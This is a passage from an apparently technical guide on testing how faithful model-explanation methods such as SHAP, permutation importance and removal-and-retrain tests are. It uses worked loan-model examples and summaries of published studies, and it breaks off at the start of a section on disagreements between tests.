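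Their subgroups can also be informative. In a random forest that predicts daily bike rentals, temperature was the most important feature under ordinary shuffling. Its importance fell when temperature was shuffled only within groups defined by season and humidity, and was zero on humid summer days.

The restricted version, however, measures what a feature adds once the others are known, so two near-duplicates can both look unimportant. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct conditional importances for Hooker and Mentch's formula. When the correlation between x₁ and x₂ rises from 0 to 0.9, the importance of each falls from 0.167 to 0.033. Both then rank below x₇, at about 0.04, although their coefficients are twice as large as that of x₇.

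Conditional permutation importance and conditional SHAP therefore treat correlated features in nearly opposite ways. Conditional SHAP spreads credit across them and can give some to a feature the model ignores. Conditional permutation importance gives an ignored feature exactly zero, because shuffling only that column leaves the model's predictions unchanged. But it can give very little to a correlated feature with a large coefficient.

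### Test for extrapolation first

Restricting the shuffling takes more work than shuffling a whole column, and it's unnecessary if ordinary shuffling stays close to the data. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test of this for random forests. A forest predicts a row's value from the training rows that share its leaves, so the average distance to those rows measures how far the forest is extrapolating.

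Even an independent feature gives distances above zero, so the test needs a baseline. Foote and Krizanc add a column of random numbers between 0 and 1 before training. They shuffle the feature of interest and compute the distance for each row, then do the same with the random column. The test statistic is the average difference between the two distances. To get a p-value, they repeatedly swap the two distances at random within each row, recompute the average, and count how often it is more extreme than the original.

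On simulated data with 500 rows and eight features, two features with a correlation of 0.75 had p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002, while the median p-value for every independent feature was above 0.5. The test also detected a pair of features that a correlation matrix would have missed, the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which are uncorrelated but completely dependent on each other. Features with a correlation of 0.25 mostly had p-values between about 0.3 and 0.8, and their importances were only slightly inflated.

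The test breaks down when there are many features, because distances in high dimensions become nearly equal. Foote and Krizanc tried up to 250 features with at most 150 rows, and the p-values of dependent features rose as features were added, whichever distance measure they used. The random column also has to be present in training, so a bank would be testing a newly trained forest instead of the one it uses, and the two might extrapolate differently. A low p-value shows only that shuffling moves rows away from the data, which wouldn't make the importance wrong in a model that is linear everywhere, like the loan formula.

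### What conditional methods need from the data

Any conditional method needs an estimate of how each feature depends on the others, which is in effect a second model with its own errors. Suppose an analyst estimates that 65% of people with a second card have a high balance, when the true share is 75%. The conditional value for C falls from 0.45 to 0.41, and C's attribution from 0.097 to 0.077, even though the bank's model has not changed.

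With two yes-or-no features, you can simply count rows. Frye and colleagues could still count with ten such features. Beyond that, the estimators make assumptions:

| Estimator | What it assumes or needs |
|---|---|
| Normal formula (Chen and colleagues) | Features follow a joint normal distribution; a good estimate of every covariance |
| Shuffled residuals on a normal scale (Borgonovo and colleagues) | Dependence has the form of a joint normal distribution, though each feature may have any shape |
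| Subgroups (Molnar and colleagues) | The feature depends on only a few others; by default, at least 30 rows per leaf |
| Adversarial random forest (Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*) | Features are nearly independent within each leaf; a suitable leaf size |

Borgonovo and colleagues first replace each value with the normal score of the same rank. They then predict one feature's scores from the others, shuffle the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions and convert the result to the original scale. The new values always stay within the feature's observed range. In the housing regression, this method reduced the importance of one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, from about 220 to 0.72.

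The adversarial random forest also handles categorical features. It starts by shuffling every column separately and training a forest to distinguish the real rows from the shuffled ones. If the forest succeeds, the method generates more realistic rows from its leaves and trains another forest, repeating this until the forest can't distinguish real rows from artificial ones. By then, the leaves should have captured the dependence between features. The method can then draw realistic values of one feature given any set of the others, without refitting.

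Leaf size involves the same trade-off as bin width did for slices. Small leaves capture the dependence well, but the feature varies little within each one, so a test can miss features that matter. Large leaves retain some correlation, so the test flags unimportant features too often.

### Give correlated features one attribution

Grouping correlated features into one player avoids the choice between the two versions of SHAP. If C and H form the group "credit use", its attribution for the applicant with both is 0.55 − 0.264 = 0.286 under either version, since no other feature needs filling in. With more features, the two versions still agree as long as the groups are independent of one another, even if the features inside each group are strongly correlated.

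Grouping features also removes confounding from the raw slice test, provided the group is independent of everything else the model uses and we slice on all of its features together. The four kinds of loan applicant are such slices, and the average score in each differs from 0.264 by exactly the group's attribution.

It's better to group correlated features before computing attributions than to add up their individual attributions afterwards. For interventional SHAP, a group's attribution equals the sum of its members' attributions if no more than two features interact at a time, but the two can differ when three or more do. Adding up permutation importances is even less reliable. Hooker and Mentch show that even for a linear model, the joint importance of two correlated features can't be recovered from their separate importances. They recommend removing or shuffling the pair together and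 retraining the model.

The drawback is that a group attribution doesn't show which of the group's features mattered. An applicant who wants to know whether the second card mattered learns only that credit use mattered. Groups make most sense for features that can't realistically change separately, such as a balance recorded in both dollars and euros. The card and the balance can change separately, so for the loan model it's better not to group them and to hold the balance fixed.

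### A simulation by Bank of England staff

A simulation by Cickovic and Serafino seems to show that even mild correlation between features makes the common attribution methods useless. They published it in June 2026 in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog. They generated datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, with an outcome that was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network, and applied SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance to each. In 500 repeats, they ranked the features by each method and compared the rankings for the top ten features with the coefficients that had generated the data.

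The rank agreement was close to 1 with independent features, but its median fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 with correlated features for most combinations of model and method, and some runs had negative agreement. For ten features, the agreement is 0.45 if the most important one drops to last place and the other nine keep their order. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

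Cickovic and Serafino conclude that these methods make it hard to identify what drives a model's behaviour, but they compare the attributions with the formula that generated the data, and the trained models may have learned something else. Suppose defaults follow 0.10 + 0.05C + 0.40H, and a bank's model has learned 0.10 + 0.25C + 0.20H. For an applicant with both features, interventional SHAP attributes 0.15 to C and 0.128 to H. This ranks C above H, which is correct for the model but the reverse of the formula's ranking, so the explanation would count as a complete failure in their simulation.

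Low agreement could therefore mean that the explanations were unfaithful, that the models had learned different weights, or both. The linear regression could help to separate these causes, because its fitted coefficients are visible. Hooker and Mentch's linear models kept the correct ranking at a correlation of 0.9 with only 2,000 rows. If the regressions in this simulation did badly with 50,000 rows and much weaker correlations, correlation alone would probably not be the reason. Large noise, features on different scales or a conditional version of SHAP could all have contributed. Applying the same methods directly to the generating formula would remove the models' errors, so any that remained would come from the explanations.

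The result is still a useful warning to anyone who reads a model's attributions as a ranking of what matters in the economy, since an error makes that ranking wrong whether it comes from the model or from the explanation. Cickovic and Serafino recommend mapping the correlations and reporting attributions for groups of related features, though they admit that defining meaningful groups can become a separate research task when many variables are correlated.

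## Score the whole explanation by rebuilding the model's predictions

The tests so far check features one at a time or in small groups, so a model with 40 features needs many tests. Selbæk and Hammer propose a single score for the whole explanation. If the explanation's curves describe how the model uses its features, their sum should reproduce the model's predictions on rows not used to build the curves. The score is easy to compute, but correlated features can make an explanation look more faithful than it is, and interactions can make it look less faithful.

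### How the test works

1. Average each feature's attributions on the training rows in 20 equal-count slices, as described earlier, merging any slice that has fewer than ten rows.
2. Join the averages with straight lines. This gives one curve per feature.
3. For each held-out row, read every curve at the row's own value and add the readings to the model's average prediction.
4. Compare the rebuilt predictions with the model's own:

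R² = 1 − Σ (prediction − rebuilt prediction)² / Σ (prediction − average prediction)²

A score of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than giving every row the average. Partial dependence and ALE already produce curves, so you can start at step 3 with them. LIME produces slopes, which you first multiply by the feature's distance from its mean.

For the loan applicant with both features, the SHAP curves give 0.264 + 0.03 + 0.256 = 0.55, which is the model's score. The other three kinds of applicant also come out exactly right, so R² is 1. If a bug swaps the two columns of attributions, each row still has the right total, which is why the earlier sum check missed this mistake. But the curves now average each feature's attributions over the other feature's slices. An applicant with only a second card gets a rebuilt score of 0.41 instead of 0.15, and R² falls to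 0.60. (If the card and the balance were unrelated, both swapped curves would be flat and R² would be 0.)

The test adds the curves without fitted weights, because a flexible model trained on the curves could repair a bad explanation and give it a good score. Even one fitted weight per feature would give the swapped attributions in the loan example a perfect score of 1, because a feature with two values has a curve with only one step, and a weight can stretch that step to any size. Selbæk and Hammer left out datasets in which more than 60% of the columns have only two values, because good curves can't be distinguished from bad ones on such data.

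They also warn against the shortcut of predicting the model's output for a new row from the attribution totals of similar rows. In SHAP, each total equals the prediction minus the average prediction, so the shortcut only averages the predictions for those similar rows. Made-up attributions with the same totals would get the same score.

### What an additive explanation can't carry

Any model can be written as the sum of a constant, one term for each feature, and terms for the interactions. When the features are independent, partial dependence gives exactly the one-feature terms. *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning* (2018) also points out this link. The interaction terms then average to zero in every slice of every feature, so no curve of a single feature can predict any part of them. Selbæk and Hammer use this to prove that the summed partial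 dependence curves have the smallest squared error of any sum of one-feature curves. Their R² is therefore the additive share of the model's variance, and the remaining variance comes from interactions.

One variant of the loan model starts at 0.10 and adds 0.40 only for applicants with both a card and a high balance. If 40% of applicants have a card, 36% have a high balance and the two are unrelated, the model's partial dependence rises by 0.144 for the card and 0.16 for the high balance. Together these curves would score 0.55, and no other pair of curves could score higher.

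In the actual loan data, where 75% of people with a card have a high balance, the same curves score 0.81 and are no longer the best. Curves with steps of 0.149 and 0.233 score the maximum, 0.850, because the interaction no longer averages to zero within slices and a curve can capture part of it. The averaged SHAP attributions have steps of 0.17 and 0.198 and score 0.846, almost the maximum.

So an explanation can be exact and still score below 1. The variant's SHAP attributions are correct for every applicant, and information is lost only when step 1 averages different attributions together. In the formula from Goldstein and colleagues where the slope of x₂ is −5 or +5 depending on x₃, the additive share is about 0.002, so even perfect attributions would score close to zero.

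A low score can mean that no additive explanation would do well, so it needs to be compared with the best score one could achieve. The partial dependence score is the right reference only when the features are independent. On Selbæk and Hammer's real datasets, 48% of the scores from other methods were above it. A safer reference is the score of an additive model fitted directly to the black box's predictions, which would be 0.850 in the variant. If that model also scores badly, the remedy is to split the data into regions where the effects agree and rebuild the predictions within each one.

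The theory also gives a way to check for dependence between features. When features are independent, fitted weights can't improve on unfitted partial dependence curves, apart from noise. In simulations with independent features, Selbæk and Hammer found that refitting changed R² by no more than 0.4% for three of their four kinds of model, and lowered it by 1.5% to 4.1% for random forests. When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.85, refitting raised R² by 3.9% for random forests and by 59% for neural networks. A large gain is a sign of dependence, but its size can't be compared between kinds of model.

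### Scores on real data

Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real datasets, with between 270 and 8,192 rows, and nine synthetic designs in which they set the strength of the interactions and correlations. On each they trained random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines, repeating everything over 20 random splits into training and test rows. These are the average R² values on the real data:

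| Source of the curves | Added as they stand | Weights refitted | Curve values shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |
| Slice averages of the predictions | | 0.781 | |

In the first column, SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 datasets, while ALE and partial dependence were too close to separate. LIME came last largely because its local models shrink their coefficients, which makes its curves too flat. Refitting recovers much of the loss.

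The ranking depends on the data. SHAP scored slightly below partial dependence on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average, as the theory predicts.

Most of SHAP's lead on real data comes from scale, since refitting the weights cuts it from 0.096 to 0.018. Selbæk and Hammer say that leaving the weights alone lowers R² by only 1% to 2% at the correlations typical of real tables. Their averages suggest a larger loss for partial dependence, which gains about 15% from refitting. They also dropped one real dataset because partial dependence failed so badly on it, for one kind of model, that it dominated the averages. Including that dataset would presumably have increased SHAP's lead.

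The last row of the table is the slice-average score given earlier. It serves as a control because SHAP and LIME need an averaging step that partial dependence and ALE don't, and that step might produce good scores even without an explanation. The control did worse than SHAP, partial dependence and ALE (with a p-value of 0.08 for ALE) but better than refitted LIME, although Selbæk and Hammer report that it did worse than every explanation method.

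The control shows that averaging alone doesn't account for SHAP's score, but averaging may still contribute to it. In the loan variant, SHAP does better than partial dependence because its curves are steeper, and its curve for the card is steeper only because high balances are more common among people with cards.

### Damaged explanations

A useful score should at least fall when someone damages the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer added increasing amounts of noise to the curves. In the most severe version, they shuffled each curve's values, so the effects kept their sizes but were matched to the wrong feature values. Shuffling pushed R² below zero for all four methods.

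They then scored the intact and damaged explanations with six metrics and counted how often each metric ranked the intact one higher. Their own metric did so 96.7% of the time. They couldn't distinguish this rate from the 98.0% for faithfulness correlation, the best of the established metrics. Infidelity, which compares attributions with the model's response to small changes in the input, ranked the shuffled explanation higher in about 65% of cases.

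Complexity and sparseness did worst, giving the intact explanation the better score only 32% and 35% of the time. Both metrics give better scores to explanations that concentrate their attributions on a few features, and random noise often increases that concentration by inflating one curve. They may still help to judge whether people can read an explanation, but a better score isn't evidence that the explanation is faithful.

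The comparison favours metrics that work on curves, because the damage was done to curves. It also covers only random damage. In practice, an explanation is more likely to credit the wrong one of two correlated features, and rebuilt predictions are much less sensitive to that error.

### A high score for a feature the model ignores

Suppose the bank removes the second card from its formula, leaving 0.10 + 0.40H, and someone explains the new model entirely by the card. Their curve is +0.156 for people with a second card and −0.104 for people without one, and they attribute nothing to the balance. This explanation is wrong about both features, but it still scores 0.44 because having a second card is correlated with the balance, which determines the model's prediction.

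Conditional SHAP does far better, even though it still credits the card: its curves reproduce the model's predictions with an R² of 0.94. Interventional SHAP, which gives the card zero credit, scores 1. An analyst comparing the two scores would choose the correct explanation. If they had only the 0.94, they would probably accept conditional SHAP's explanation and wrongly conclude that the bank uses the card.

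When two features are near-duplicates, the score can't distinguish a correct explanation from one that credits the wrong feature. If the data record each balance in both dollars and euros and the model uses only the dollars, an explanation that gives all the credit to the euros will still rebuild every prediction perfectly.

One way to expose such errors is to shuffle the suspect column in the held-out rows, run the model on the altered rows and score the explanation again. Shuffling cards among the loan applicants lowers the score of the explanation that credits only the card from 0.44 to −0.44, and that of conditional SHAP from 0.94 to 0.84. Interventional SHAP stays at 1. Where shuffling would create impossible rows, the paired changes and strata described earlier are better checks on the individual feature.

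### Score each slice separately

A good overall score can also hide a group of people for whom the explanation fits badly. In the loan variant with the interaction, the SHAP curves score 0.846 overall, but the errors are very uneven:

| Applicants | C | H | Model's score | Rebuilt score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.081 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.251 |
| 60 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.279 |
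| 300 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.449 |

For the 60 people with a high balance and no card, the rebuilt score is nearly three times the real one. The average size of the error is 0.076 among people with a card and 0.035 among people without.

The average absolute error is a better measure within slices than R² or the average signed error. R² divides by the variance of the predictions in the slice, so it is undefined for people without a card, who all score 0.10 in this model. Positive and negative errors cancel in the signed average, which is within 0.001 of zero in both groups.

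Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, carried out one of the first audits of this kind across demographic groups. They defined fidelity mainly as the share of cases in which the explanation's own simple model gives the same class as the black box, and measured two gaps:

gap from average = overall fidelity − fidelity in the worst-served group

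gap between groups = average absolute difference in fidelity over all pairs of groups

They trained logistic regressions and neural networks on four datasets, covering income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. LIME's overall fidelity was above 85% in every case. But for a neural network trained on the bar exam data, its fidelity for one racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. Its fidelity differed between men and women by 20.6 points for a neural network that predicted income, but by 2.4 points for a logistic regression on the same data, probably because a linear explanation fits that model better.

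SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, because its attributions by definition add up to the prediction for everyone. The swapped attributions in the loan example would have no gaps either. Gaps appeared once Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanation to fewer features, as people often do to make it readable.

They tried to close LIME's gaps by refitting its local models with extra weight on the examples the first fit misclassified. This narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, though differences of 1 to 2 points remained. The group with the worst explanations wasn't always the smallest.

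*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) compared six attribution methods on data about credit, school performance and reoffending. One of its fidelity measures is how far the prediction moves when a little noise is added to every feature outside an explanation's top five. This measure differed significantly between groups in 11 of 36 combinations of method, model and dataset, and seven of those 11 involved neural networks.

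Across all measures, including the stability and sparsity of the explanations, 30 of 162 tests were significant. Chance alone would produce about eight if the tests were independent. Each test compared only five averages per group, all from random splits of the same dataset, so a significant result may not hold for new people.

More data from the worse-served group may not help much. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, simulated several possible causes of LIME's gaps between groups. Unequal sample sizes produced a gap of at most 1.6 percentage points, but the gap for neural networks rose as high as 27.6 points when a feature was related to the outcome differently in the two groups. This difference is an interaction between the group and the feature, so it makes sense to look for poorly explained groups where the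 groups' ICE curves diverge.

In the largest of these studies, *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) applied six attribution methods to five language models, mostly on pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". Their measures of explanation quality differed significantly by gender in 72.4% of 5,040 comparisons, and in 54.8% the difference was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation. The differences persisted when they trained two of the models from scratch on perfectly balanced data, so they concluded that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the gap.

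That conclusion may be too strong, because a model can treat the genders differently even after training on balanced data. A classifier could learn to detect only female words and label every other sentence male. Deleting "she" would change its prediction and deleting "he" would not, so a measure based on deleting words would differ by gender even if every explanation were correct. Dhaini and colleagues found that, for a given model, the faithfulness measures often favoured the same gender whichever attribution method they used, which also suggests that the model is a large part of the cause.

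## Cross-check by removing features

If a feature contributed a lot to a prediction, removing it should change the prediction a lot. For example, you can delete the word "she" from a sentence and rerun the classifier. Removal tests don't need slices, so they also work for inputs such as pixels, where slicing makes little sense. Most of the research on them uses images. They are still standard advice, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a set of recommendations for models that analyze tissue slides, lists them as a check on faithfulness.

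Few models accept a missing input, so in practice you replace the feature with another value, such as zero, its average or a grey patch. The choice of replacement can greatly change the result.

### Deletion, insertion and related scores

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the two best-known tests in *RISE* (2018). The deletion test has three steps:

1. Rank the features of one input from the highest attribution to the lowest.
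2. Replace the top feature and run the model, then replace the next one as well, and continue until no original feature is left.
3. Plot the model's score against the share of features removed and compute the area under the curve. A small area is good, because the score fell early.

The insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order, so a larger area is better. In the deletion test, for the loan applicant with both features and a replacement value of 0, deleting H first takes the score from 0.55 to 0.15 to 0.10, an area of 0.24. Deleting C first takes it from 0.55 to 0.50 to 0.10, an area of 0.41. Both tests depend only on the order of the features, so attributions of 0.03 for C and 0.04 for H would do as well as the correct ones.

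Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use single points on these curves. DeYoung and colleagues formalised them in 2020 for ERASER, a benchmark for explanations that highlight words:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with the top k features removed)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only the top k features kept)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. With k = 1, the loan applicant's values are 0.40 and 0.05.

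To test the numbers as well as their order, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, draw random sets S of a fixed size and compute

faithfulness correlation = corr( sum of the attributions in S, f(x) − f(x with S replaced) )

Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying every attribution by ten doesn't change it. It also needs more than a few features. With two features removed one at a time, there are only two points, so the correlation is 1 for any attribution that ranks H above C.

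Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, does penalise errors of scale:

infidelity = E[ ( Σ Iᵢφᵢ − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )² ]

Here, I is a random change to the input and φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. Because the formula multiplies the two, φᵢ has to be a slope. For the loan model, slopes of 0.05 and 0.40 give an infidelity of zero. The SHAP attributions of 0.03 and 0.256 are correct, but they would fail the test unless you first divided each one by its feature's distance from the mean (0.6 and 0.64).

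When features interact, no attribution can pass every removal test. In the variant of the loan model that adds 0.40 only for applicants with both features, the score falls by 0.40 whether you remove the card, the balance or both. The first two tests require attributions of 0.40 each, and the third requires them to sum to 0.40. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts Models*, measure the mismatch for a set S as

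deletion error = | f(x) − f(x with S removed) − sum of the attributions in S |

You et al. show that for a product of yes-or-no features, the total error over all sets grows exponentially with the number of features, whatever the attribution. The number of sets also grows exponentially, so this is less severe than it sounds. With 20 features, their bound is about 0.18 per set for a function that returns 0 or 1. They explain the error by correlation between features, but their proof relies only on interaction between features.

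### The replacement value decides what you test

The loan applicant with both features gives quite different results with three reasonable replacements:

| Replacement value | Drop when H is removed | Drop when C is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Average over all applicants | 0.256 | 0.03 |
| Average over applicants with the same value of the other feature | 0.10 | 0.008 |

The first row reproduces the formula's coefficients, and the second reproduces the interventional SHAP attributions. In the third row, removing H has little effect because three quarters of people with a card have a high balance anyway. For an applicant with neither feature, replacing values with 0 changes nothing, so attributions of −0.02 and −0.144 would look wrong.

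The fairest way to replace a removed feature is the way the attribution method does it, but this makes the test partly circular. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, point out that the perturbation can be defined so that SHAP or LIME gets a perfect score. Such a test can catch computational mistakes, but it can't show that one method's definition is better than another's.

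With images, even deletion and insertion can disagree. You et al. compared seven methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, replacing pixels with grey rather than blurring them because blurring may leave part of a feature visible. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from a blank image to the real one, had the best deletion score of the seven (0.24) and the worst insertion score (0.32).

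*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from a real image and insertion from an artificial one. The paper also reports that sharp attribution maps tend to do better on deletion and coarse ones on insertion, so a method's rank can depend on how sharp its maps are.

### Removed features make unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to removal tests is that an input with features removed is unlike anything in the model's training data. Shuffling columns can cause the same problem. If the score drops, the model may have lost important information, or it may only be handling an unfamiliar input badly.

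Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters. Their image classifier correctly classified 76.68% of ImageNet test images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the damaged images still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

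They therefore proposed ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Compute attributions for every training and test input.
2. In each input, replace the top t% of features with an average value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training data and measure its accuracy on the altered test data.
4. Repeat for several values of t, and compare the results with random removal.

The faster the accuracy falls, the better the attribution. Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking in a simulation where only four of 16 features mattered. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 useless features were removed.

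On three image datasets, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did worse than removing features at random. Two other methods, which use 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better. One combines the squared gradients across the copies, and the other takes the variance of the gradients.

### ROAD and the shape of the hole

Retraining has its own problem, because the new model can learn from which pixels are missing. *Evaluating Feature Attribution* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that detects whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a good attribution ranks highest removes the object, but the retrained model can still identify the side from where the pixels are missing. Its accuracy stays high, so the good attribution gets a bad score.

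Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removed pixels hard to detect. Rong and colleagues report that with this filling, the ranking of attribution methods depends less on whether the most or the least important pixels are removed first. Retraining also made little difference to the results, so they dropped it, which cut the evaluation from 100 minutes to 43 seconds.

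Both tests can favor blurry attributions. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; latest version at a 2026 workshop) begins by comparing two kinds of random removal on photographs of birds. Retrained models reached 71% accuracy when scattered pixels covering half of each image were erased, but 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was erased, although neither pattern contains any information about a model.

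They then applied two simple smoothing filters to real attribution maps. Smoothing can't add information about the model, yet it usually improved the scores. The filters improved the average ROAR score in 74 and 76 of 81 comparisons, and the ROAD score in 76 and 78. This makes the success of the two best methods in the original ROAR experiments less impressive, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that those methods tended to remove whole objects.

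### Fine-tuning, and a repair of ROAR

Fine-tuning, or further training an existing model, is a compromise between leaving the model unchanged and retraining it from scratch. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng et al., 2024) fine-tunes the model on randomly masked inputs. The masks don't depend on the explanation, so they can't leak its choice of features into the training. The evaluation also limits how much it removes at once, to keep inputs close to those used in fine-tuning. The paper reports that this method judged explanations more reliably than earlier tests on several types of data, but it leaves fine-tuning with little training data to future work.

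*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., 2026) argues that ROAR's poor results for well-known methods come largely from how it treats negative attributions. ROAR removes the highest values first, so features with large negative attributions stay in the data. These features may be very informative, and the retrained model can use them.

This check can fail badly, as it does on the loan data. Suppose you replace each applicant's highest-attributed feature with its average and refit a flexible model to the bank's scores. H has the highest attribution for the 360 people with a high balance. For the other 640, its attribution is −0.144, so you remove C instead. The balance is now missing exactly when it is high, so the refitted model still recovers 99.5% of the variance in the scores. If you rank by size and ignore the sign, you remove H for everyone,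 and the figure falls to 53%.

Cai and colleagues also turn the test around by keeping the top features and removing the rest, so that high accuracy is good. Their cheapest version fine-tunes only the network's final layer, which leaves most of the original model intact. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training epochs, it runs about 100 times faster than full retraining. They pair it with a version that removes the features with the largest attributions, regardless of sign, and measure the area between the two accuracy curves. A larger area is better:

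| Data and network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR10, WideResNet | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| STL10, EfficientNet | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet, Swin transformer | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than random removal on the first three datasets when 90% of the features were removed. Cai and colleagues averaged all their results over five runs.

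They suggest that Integrated Gradients did badly on the transformer partly because contributions can cancel along the straight path from baseline to input. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns zero to both features, although changing either one alone changes the output.

The criticism of ROAR is convincing, but the evidence for the proposed replacement is weaker. Cai and colleagues defend the new test by pointing out that Integrated Gradients usually ranks first, as theory leads them to expect. But the test is supposed to determine whether that method deserves to rank first. They also replace removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which probably helps it. A model with planted features, whose correct attributions are known, would give a better check of the test.

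### Retraining changes the question

Even a perfect retraining test wouldn't measure what the original model used. In the loan example, you can remove a column by setting it to its average and leaving the formula alone, or by fitting a new model to the bank's scores without that column. The share of the variance in the original scores that remains is:

| Column removed | Same formula | Refitted model |
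|---|---|---|
| H | 16% | 53% |
| C | 99% | 99% |

Without H, the refitted model can only predict the two slice averages for the card. These recover 53% of the variance because the card is a fairly good clue to the balance, although the original formula never used it as one. If the bank removes C from its formula, a model refitted without H still recovers 44% of the variance from the card, even though the formula no longer uses the card at all.

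Retraining therefore measures how much of a feature's information the other features can replace. Suppose a balance is recorded in both dollars and euros, and the original model uses only the dollars. Removing the dollar column would take away that model's most important input, but a retrained model would use the euros instead and lose no accuracy.

ROAR tests the original model even less directly because it retrains on recorded outcomes. Suppose again that the risk of default follows 0.10 + 0.05C + 0.40H, but the bank's model has learned 0.10 + 0.25C + 0.20H. A faithful attribution ranks C first. A retrained model explains 99% of the variance in risk without C but only 53% without H, so ROAR would give a higher score to the unfaithful ranking, which puts H first.

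Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model isn't the one they explained, but they think a drop in accuracy makes it very likely that the removed inputs were informative to the original model. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR more cautiously, as an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

A test by Rawal and colleagues avoids both damaged inputs and recorded outcomes. It predicts the model's output for each row from the most similar rows, comparing them only on the features that the explanation ranks highest. They report that, in their experiments, it detected every explanation manipulated to hide the use of a protected characteristic. But a feature can also score well on this test by predicting the output without affecting it, as the card does when the bank ignores it.

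### A test on student data

In a September 2026 preprint, *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues applied remove-and-retrain to models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. They trained boosted trees on 13 features, such as the student's accuracy so far and the difficulty of the problem. They then ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value, removed the top k and retrained the model.

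The table shows the AUC on the larger of their two datasets, which has about 2.6 million answers. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. With all 13 features, the AUC was 0.777.

| Features removed | SHAP | Split gain | Permutation importance | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
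| 3 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.757 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.586 | 0.708 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.688 |

SHAP clearly beat random removal, but so did permutation importance and split gain, which measures how much a feature's splits improve the fit of the trees. Permutation importance also did better than SHAP at seven features. Padi and colleagues conclude that SHAP is competitive but not uniquely faithful. If they had compared SHAP only with random removal, the same results would have looked like strong support for SHAP in particular.

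Removing whole columns has an advantage over the image tests because every row loses the same features, so the pattern of missing values can't reveal anything. Replaceable information is still a problem. A student's position in the question sequence and the session number have a rank correlation of 0.92, so retraining can't show which of the two the original model relied on. Padi and colleagues also tested only the overall ranking, not the explanations for individual students, which are what a teacher would see.

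The test did find a serious bug. An early version of the model measured a skill's difficulty by the average result on all answers for that skill except the current one. Within each skill, this feature had only two possible values, one for correct answers and one for incorrect ones, so the trees could use it to tell whether the current answer was correct. That shortcut failed on new students. AUC fell from about 0.77 to 0.63, and the feature received 36% of the total attribution. The faithfulness check failed until Padi and colleagues fixed the encoding. The fault was in the model, which the attribution may well have described faithfully.

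### When removal and slices disagree

If you keep the model fixed and replace a feature with its value in another slice, the removal test is the same as the paired change described earlier. It should agree with a comparison within strata if the strata hold the other relevant features fixed and both tests average over the same kinds of rows. For it to agree with a comparison of the raw slices, there must also be no confounding.

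When the tests disagree, the pattern usually suggests where to look:

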